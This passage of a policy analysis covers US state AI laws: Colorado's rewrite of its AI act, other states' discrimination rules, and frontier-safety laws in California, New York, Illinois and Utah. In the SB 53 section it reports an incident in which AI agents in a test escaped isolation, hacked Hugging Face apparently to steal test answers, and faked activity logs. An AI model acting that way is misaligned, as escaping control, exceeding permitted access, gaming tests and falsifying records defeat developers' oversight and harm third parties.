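An attempt to amend the act failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis then put the act on the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to deal with a $783 million budget shortfall. Much of the shortfall came from tax breaks in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the federal law from which the Senate had removed the moratorium seven weeks earlier. Legislators introduced four rival bills on the AI act, and more than 150 lobbyists worked on them, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* (2025).

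Rodriguez's own bill would have cut back the appeals process and the long disclosures, but companies would still have had to explain why an algorithm had rejected someone for a job interview or insurance coverage. The sponsors thought they had a deal until late on Sunday, August 24, when Rodriguez offered an amendment on joint and several liability. Under that rule, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the parties responsible. If a small employer's hiring tool discriminated and the employer could not pay, a rejected applicant could have collected the full damages from the tool's developer.

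Technology companies said no other state had such a rule for AI and that developers would leave Colorado. By Monday, Rodriguez no longer had the votes, so he reduced his bill to a delay of the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* describes the collapse in detail. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 act in the House, took her name off the bill in frustration. She said technology companies "didn’t want to be responsible for the products that they make".

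The act covered anyone who used a high-risk system, so its opponents included employers and public bodies that had never built an AI model. School boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February. The Boulder Chamber, a business group, said it knew of companies that had paused expansions or were thinking of leaving the state.

The House approved the delay by 48 to 14 (National Law Review, *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act*, 2025). The Senate's final vote was 29 to 3 (Colorado General Assembly, *Floor Vote*, 2025), and Polis signed the bill on August 28. *Business Law Today* argued that this was no victory for the industry because the act was "still standing". That was true, but its supporters had just failed to pass even a weaker version with stronger liability, and they had one more regular session before the duties began.

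### What the working group agreed before xAI sued

In October 2025, Polis convened a working group that met privately. Business and technology groups often disagreed with civil rights and labor groups, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The group again struggled with liability, appeals and definitions. On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that it had unanimously agreed on a replacement. Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) reported that day that a multibillion-dollar technology company had recently decided to leave the state and had mentioned the AI act among its concerns.

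The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) was a complete draft bill that would repeal the 2024 provisions without replacing the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments or the risk-management programs. It would keep documentation from developers, notices to consumers, an explanation after a bad outcome, correction of wrong data, and human review. Developers' main duties would begin on January 1, 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) summarized the draft as removing the audit requirements and focusing on transparency.

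When xAI sued on April 9, it attacked duties that the working group had agreed 23 days earlier to abolish. The draft also exempted general chatbots if they were not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy banned such uses. xAI could probably have made the ordinary version of Grok qualify.

The rewrite was also a reason Weiser and xAI agreed later that month to pause their case. According to their joint motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), Weiser did not intend to write rules until the session ended, or to enforce anything until the rules were finished, because legislators were trying to amend the act.

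Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. Senate Democrats said it would enact many of the working group's recommendations (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Committee Unanimously Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework* (2026)). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record, shows how quickly it moved:

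- May 7: the Senate passed it 34 to 1.
- May 9: the House passed an amended version 57 to 6.
- May 12: the Senate accepted the amendments, again by 34 to 1.
- May 14: Polis signed it.

### Did the lawsuit change anything?

Several of the changes Colorado legislators made to the March draft after the suit favored consumers, which suggests they were not retreating from xAI and the Justice Department. The draft gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could seek penalties. The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives them 60, and that grace period expires in 2030. The draft said a consumer "may request" human review, and the act adds that the company "shall provide" an opportunity for it where commercially reasonable.

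Other changes went in the opposite direction. The act drops a sentence from the draft that let the attorney general ask a court to prevent future violations even after a company had fixed the first one. The act's title also omits the draft's reference to protection from "unlawful discrimination", which could be a response to the lawsuit or just an editorial change. None of these changes looks like a surrender to the plaintiffs, since the draft had already met their main demands.

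The suit may have made legislators more eager to finish, but the pause made finishing less urgent, since Weiser had promised not to enforce the old act on June 30. The broad agreement reached in March, after two failed rewrites in 2025, explains the lopsided votes better than anything that happened in court.

Trump's December order is harder to rule out as a cause. It came two months after the working group began and three months before it finished. Consumer advocates may have preferred a modest law to one the federal government was determined to overturn, but this is only a guess because the group met in private. The order can't explain why the rewrite began, because Polis had wanted one since 2024, but it may have strengthened the business side in the final months.

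A legal analysis in Mondaq (2026), which carries articles by law firms, gives the federal government a larger role. It attributes Colorado's action to complaints from both the federal government and industry, and describes the signing as "likely in response to" a series of developments that includes xAI's suit. The dates support the claim about industry but not the claim about the suit, at least as an explanation of what the new act says.

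### The two acts compared

The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology" and avoids the term "artificial intelligence". This technology processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, predictions and similar outputs. The act's duties apply when such an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The act covers nearly the same areas of life as the old law but omits legal services.

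| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessments | At least yearly | Dropped |
| Risk-management program | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Training data, limitations, bias tests | Intended uses, categories of training data, limitations, instructions |
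| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public posting is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | The main reasons | A description of the decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from some duties under certain conditions | No general exemption |

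The state's summary of the 2024 act lists an appeal with human review, although the analysis on Mondaq says the act did not include it. The new act describes the review in much more detail. The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the decision, must look at the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. A company can refuse if review is not commercially reasonable, which could be a large or small loophole depending on the attorney general's rules.

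The hiring tool that deducts points for gaps in a résumé shows what Colorado lost. Under the old act, an employer that wanted the legal presumption had to assess the tool for discrimination, and would have had a good chance of noticing that it rejected women more often. Under the new act, a woman rejected by the tool learns that software played a part, and she can ask a person to reconsider. But the gap in her résumé is real, so she has no false data to correct and no right to have the score changed. The reviewer may still decide to interview her, but the new act doesn't require anyone to count how many other women the tool rejected for the same reason.

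She can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and the new act helps her somewhat. It states that both developers and deployers can be liable when covered technology materially influences a discriminatory decision, and it divides the fault between them. A developer is liable only for uses it supported. A contract can't shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. But proving a disparate impact requires data about everyone who applied, and an applicant usually sees only her own rejection.

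### Gutted or refined?

Jones Walker, a law firm that advises businesses, called the working group's draft the clearest case of "global AI regulatory retrenchment", and its *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) says the final text confirms this. The analysis on Mondaq likewise says Colorado "watered down" its law. Both are telling corporate clients how much work has disappeared, and neither comes from a civil rights group that regrets losing the old act.

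The sponsors call the act a compromise. Rodriguez said it strikes "an appropriate balance", in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). He also said that people who lose a job or a home to an automated decision deserve to know what criteria went into it. The act falls slightly short of that. It requires a description of the decision and of the technology's role and, on request, the types and sources of personal data, whereas the 2024 act required the reasons for the decision. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) calls the new framework "narrower and more practical".

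The better evidence for the favorable reading is that people with no interest in saving companies money supported the new act. At the Senate committee hearing on May 5, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition testified in support, along with the Colorado Technology Association. Titone, who had abandoned the 2025 bill in disgust, sponsored the new act. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), no witness asked the committee to reject the bill outright. But Consumer Reports, two labor groups and the research institute Data & Society wanted amendments, and so did the state's Chamber of Commerce and a lobby for credit-reporting companies.

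These groups may have supported the 2026 compromise because it was the best law they could still get, not because they thought it better than the 2024 act. The compromise gutted the act's protection against discrimination by removing every duty to look for discrimination or prevent it. It is still a reasonable law about fair procedure, and in places a stronger one than the 2024 act. It also covers some companies more fully. Small employers lose their partial exemption, and banks lose the provision that counted them as compliant if they were examined under suitable federal or state guidance. A lender can, however, use its existing federal notices if they contain what Colorado requires.

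Most of the act applies to hospitals and other health-care entities only when they hire people, though they must also give patients a general notice and explain automated decisions about financial aid. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 full-time staff for the first budget year. Companies still risk up to $20,000 per violation, but with so little staff added to enforce the act, they may not expect many cases.

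Colorado legislators were still willing to regulate other uses of AI. In the same session, they passed a chatbot safety law that requires companies to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and respond properly when someone mentions suicide. It takes effect on the same day as SB 26-189, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In his order, Trump had promised to exempt child safety, among other subjects, from the proposed federal law.

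### A law that nobody can yet enforce

Weiser's department proposed rules in August 2026, took comments until late October and adopted the final version on November 19. The rules confirm that loan servicing and debt collection count as financial services. They also narrow the possible loophole in human review by requiring a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable to support its refusal with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the cost of the review and the potential harm to the consumer, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

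Companies must comply from January 1, 2027, but the April court order still protects them from Attorney General Weiser. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session. It bars Weiser from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI has not yet had to make. So he cannot wait for the ruling and then investigate or punish a company for what it did in January.

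If xAI's 28 days to ask for the injunction started on November 19, its deadline is December 17. But in late November the attorney general still had to issue a legal opinion on the rules, which become final 20 days after publication. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI might not file at all. In that case there would be no ruling to start the 14-day period, and Weiser would probably have to ask the court to lift its order.

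xAI has less to complain about than it did in April. The new act has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no diversity exemption, so the two counts of the Justice Department's equal protection case have lost their targets. The company could still object to the required disclosures or to the section on developers' liability. Meanwhile, as Jones Walker points out, ordinary discrimination suits can go ahead whatever happens to the injunction.

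### Other states

Most prominent recent state AI laws either regulate the safety of the most powerful models or target particular uses such as chatbots and deepfakes, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026). Few states have followed Colorado in regulating consequential decisions across the economy. Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto in Connecticut in 2024, an early sign of how hard it would be to pass such laws.

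Virginia came closest in early 2025, when its legislature passed House Bill 2094, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden the AI industry, especially smaller firms, and that existing laws already prohibited discrimination. The veto left federal officials with nothing to challenge. It came before the House proposed its moratorium and nearly nine months before Trump's executive order.

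The first version of Texas's bill, from late 2024, was much like Colorado's and included a duty of reasonable care and impact assessments. The law that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 instead forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a disparate impact is not enough on its own to prove intent. The Trump administration's theory allows this kind of discrimination law. A Texas employer violates the law if it programs its software to reject women, but not if the software penalizes résumé gaps without anyone meaning to exclude women. In the second case, the employer could still face a claim under federal employment law.

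Illinois, by contrast, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the *effect* of discriminating against people in a protected class. The rule comes from House Bill 3773, a 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act. It covers hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Employers must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after Trump signed his order. An Illinois employer using the résumé tool could be liable even if nobody had meant any harm, and the applicant could sue after first filing a charge with the state. Neither Colorado act allowed applicants to sue.

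California also relied on its existing employment law. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, clarify that the state's ban on employment discrimination, including disparate impact, applies to automated decision systems. The regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but whether an employer tested can count as evidence in a lawsuit. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Separate rules from the state's privacy agency are closer to Colorado's new act. From January 1, 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy law must give notice when they use automated technology for significant decisions, explain its use on request, and often let people opt out. These rules contain no general duty to prevent discrimination.

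The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of these measures, and Trump's order named none of them. Illinois is the most surprising omission, because its law explicitly imposes liability for discriminatory effects, and Trump had told the attorney general in April 2025 to look for ways to defeat such state laws. One possible reason is that the Illinois law adds little to federal disparate-impact law, so a suit would have to attack both. Colorado's act, by contrast, was a separate statute with its own duties and terms, and it had not yet taken effect.

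The Illinois and California rules also require less of businesses in advance. An employer in either state can comply without writing a yearly assessment of each tool, and only has to defend its results if someone complains. The measures in Colorado and Virginia and the first Texas bill would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone was harmed, but none of those duties took effect.

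## How did the catastrophe laws fare in the states?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first catastrophe bill, Senate Bill 1047, in September 2024. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced that February, would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm, and have a "kill switch" to shut a model down. Eight of the state's members of Congress had written to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener used SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. SB 53 relies on disclosure and has no mandatory audits, kill switch or new liability rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy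 and Consumer Protection described it as "much narrower" than SB 1047.

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted catastrophe laws, and none has repealed or suspended its law. But legislators in California and New York made substantial concessions to pass theirs, and a related bill in Utah failed after the White House opposed it. Only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of the duties in Illinois begin a year later.

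### How SB 53 passed

Wiener proposed SB 53's main transparency duties in July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute. The California Senate had already approved an earlier version 37 to 0, so that vote is poor evidence of support for the final law.

Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for Washington to agree on one. OpenAI lobbied against the bill. In a public letter to Newsom that summer, it argued that small firms should not carry burdens meant for large ones: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Most of that objection did not apply to SB 53, which already had a revenue threshold.

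*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. The late cut in the bill's maximum penalty was part of a longer retreat that began with SB 1047.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after Trump signed his executive order. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office said the law would help both innovation and public safety. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener said in February that it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same. He also predicted that audits might return under California's next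 governor.

### SB 53's first year

The first accusation of a violation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping its own safety commitments, which SB 53 makes binding. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The state attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

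In September, the group accused OpenAI again, saying the company had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 in either case.

By then the law had failed in a much more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal tests had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

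SB 53 lists a model escaping its developer's control as a danger, but the state did not treat the hack as a reportable incident. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". The statute requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the hack hurt nobody.

A model's deception of its developer can also be reportable, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's test was about hacking rather than deception, so the state's conclusion is open to argument, at least for the faked logs. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

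Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's audits would at least have let outsiders check OpenAI's safeguards regularly. The researchers who investigated had access only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought the federal government should write the rules.

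In August, however, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said this could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for such safeguards, but he thought the rules might still be needed.

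California's legislators left SB 53's duties unchanged but added to the law with two bills about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9. They create a mandatory register for firms that audit AI systems and a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, no developer has to get an audit, but having one can reduce its legal liability.

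Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster and to convene experts on strengthening AI safety law within two months. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), he asked them to consider auditors inside frontier companies, outside checks of safety frameworks, a kill switch, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom was considering the two requirements from it that SB 53 had left out.

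Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The claims described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) rest on California's older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, not on SB 53. Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

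The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would probably have allowed this suit, because it exempted general laws that apply to AI as they do to other technology. So the most serious state case yet against a frontier developer may not have required a catastrophe law.

SB 53 remains on the books, but there is little public sign that California has used it. The law may have changed what companies publish or how carefully they test their models, but this is hard to see from outside. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November assessment by thirteen authors for the Carnegie Endowment, takes a hopeful view. It calls the law a "critical first step" and describes it as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. It also says California should make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency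 Services, which handles incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that released such a model would have broken the law even if it had published a framework and followed it. The bill did not create a license, so no official would have reviewed a model before its release.

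The bill then waited half a year for Governor Kathy Hochul. By custom, New York's legislators don't send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, as MultiState explains. She can also make her signature conditional on "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass the following year. Sponsors have little bargaining power because the governor can veto the bill.

Hochul opened with a proposal "nearly verbatim to California SB 53", according to City & State New York (2025). The talks seemed to reach a stalemate, but legislative leaders eventually won some of their provisions back. The largest cuts remained:

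| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main threshold | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | Same number of operations, with the heaviest duties for developers above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Unsafe models | Developer may not release them | No ban on release |

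The penalties come from Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* and from Fisher Phillips, a law firm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives the original threshold for models, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the revenue test, which is the same as California's.

New York's final law is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, fines for repeat violations can be three times as high, and the state is setting up a new office to receive the reports.

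Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she made clear that she was signing on the basis of the agreed changes. The state Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1 in January and the Assembly passed them in March, according to AI Law Wiki. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026. The June text was therefore on the books for about three months, although most of it was due to be replaced.

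The order probably had little to do with the cuts. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes them to pressure from the technology industry. Copying SB 53 was also unlikely to placate the White House, which had attacked that law at length in its November draft order. And Hochul signed the bill when she could have used the order as a reason to veto it or keep negotiating.

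### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light regulation of AI, made him its main target. Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it spent roughly $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. An Associated Press story in Newsday attributed the spending to anger at his AI legislation. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating the industry.

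He narrowly lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. Lasher led by 39 percent to 35 percent with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

The race was close enough that $8 million of attacks could have decided it, but nobody can separate the effect of the AI ads from the other influences on the result. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that groups with ties to Anthropic spent about $19 million to help Bores, more than twice the AI money spent against him. A group backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, spent another $10 million promoting Lasher, who also had the retiring congressman's support.

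The result is also weak evidence that voters disliked the RAISE Act. Lasher had co-sponsored it, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so voters who wanted to punish support for AI regulation had no reason to prefer him. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Fortune that it was too early to call either side's election strategy a success or a failure. By then, political groups on both sides had spent more than $50 million nationally on the 2026 elections, with the groups favoring AI safety spending somewhat more than their opponents.

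If the campaign was meant to frighten other legislators, it did not work in Illinois. The House there passed a catastrophe bill with no opposing votes in May, less than four weeks before the primary, and the governor signed it 13 days after Bores lost. The ads may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills at all, but that would be very hard to detect.

### Illinois adds an audit

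Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in late May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) also reports a unanimous House vote. AI safety advocates and some of the industry supported the bill (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6, saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

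Illinois's law uses California's computing and revenue thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins, a law firm.

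Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which no other state does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor's full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a redacted summary. The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could still pass. But a state with audits would not have to wait for a watchdog group to notice a broken promise, as California has done twice.

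A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and a requirement for basic company disclosures take effect on January 1, 2027. Most of the other duties, including the audits, begin on January 1, 2028, which gives Congress more than a year to override the audit requirement before any company has to meet it.

Illinois enacted the law seven months after Trump's order, while the threat to states' broadband money was still unresolved. That threat seems to have worried Illinois legislators less than it worried legislators in Missouri.

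The Illinois act, the third state catastrophe law, gives some support to the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, describe the act as another piece of that patchwork. But the complaint is much weaker here than for AI laws in general, because the three statutes cover nearly the same companies and risks. A developer could meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest, and could use a single framework with small changes. Legislators estimate that the three states have about 40 percent of the American AI market, which Capitol News Illinois describes as enough to create a national standard in practice.

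Some conservatives outside government accept this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

No fourth state had joined them by that late October comparison. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. State Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's bill, so interest in these laws is not limited to Democrats.

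### The White House and Utah's bill

Another Republican, Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, came closer to passing one. His House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, protected employees who reported safety concerns, and imposed civil penalties on companies that did not comply. A committee backed it unanimously early in 2026, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

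The White House intervened on February 12 with a one-sentence memo, White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which said it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no reasons and cites no law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported three days later that it had gone to the majority leader of the Utah Senate, also a Republican. White House officials had already spoken to Fiefia several times and told him that no change would make the bill acceptable, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*.

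Fiefia argued for the bill on the House floor anyway. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" it, or set it aside, and that the House never held a final vote. The law firm Mintz (2026) quotes a joint letter in which Republican state lawmakers protested against officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states".

Besides addressing catastrophe, the bill required frontier companies to publish child-protection plans. Fiefia's main example in the debate was a teenager who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. A group of parents wrote to the governor and legislative leaders in support of the bill, according to News From The States. This focus on children should have helped the bill, given the administration's earlier assurances about child safety laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group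 that favors AI regulation, cited the memo as proof that those assurances meant little.

The administration has never fully explained its objection. The bill's Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, asked. Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes moved ahead in the same session, which suggests that the White House mainly disliked the rules for frontier developers. Officials told Fiefia that no amendment would be enough, when they could have asked him to drop the catastrophe provisions and keep the child-protection plans, which suggests that they objected to more than the catastrophe provisions.

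The Utah bill failed even though it focused on the largest developers and also addressed child safety. The White House had much more influence over Utah's Republican legislators than over the Democrats who governed California, New York and Illinois. Its task was also easier because the bill had not yet passed.

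## Why would federal bills take over catastrophe laws and leave civil rights laws alone?

The leading federal bills would replace state catastrophe laws because they offer a federal substitute. They offer none for state discrimination laws and would mostly leave those alone. The executive order of December 2025 took nearly the opposite approach, naming Colorado's discrimination act but not California's catastrophe law, SB 53.

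The main bill came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the ten-year moratorium, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed it. In June 2026 they proposed overriding state laws on how companies build AI models. Seven weeks later they narrowed the override to three kinds of duty, all closely tied to catastrophic risk. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Congress had enacted none of these versions by early December.

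### The White House framework of March 2026

Under the December order, two White House officials were to write a proposal for Congress, and the White House published it on March 20. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the proposal was for a "minimally burdensome national standard", almost the same phrase as in the order. States would have lost the power to regulate AI development but kept their general laws.

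This proposal would have preempted SB 53, because that law's duties apply only to companies that train frontier models. It would have left ordinary bans on employment discrimination in place. Its effect on a hiring law that singles out AI, such as the one in Illinois, is less clear, because such a law is neither a general law nor a rule about AI development.

The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", while CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, welcomed it.

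Another plan was to attach preemption to child-safety bills. Parents' groups had helped defeat the moratorium, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had said she would accept preemption once Congress protected children online. A legislator who wanted those protections would have had to accept the loss of state AI laws as well, or vote against both.

### The administration turns to frontier models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Trump's officials then changed course. For months they had dismissed worries about AI and national security, and had responded mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. After the announcement, the president signed an order for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. Some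 officials even considered mandatory licensing, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

On June 12 the administration went beyond voluntary measures and used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic could obey only by withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock considers this effectively a licensing system. He objects that officials improvised it from powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process, though he does not say the decision was wrong.

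By December the administration had moved further in this direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as in effect approving advanced models before their release, and reports that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. SB 53, which the White House had once attacked in a draft as burdensome, requires no audits.

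None of this made the White House friendlier to state catastrophe laws. If anything, it strengthened the argument for displacing them, because officials who treat a model as a national security matter have a reason to want Washington to control it. It also changed what Congress could agree on. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and Trahan wrote that she joined him because of Mythos.

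### The June draft and the line between building and using

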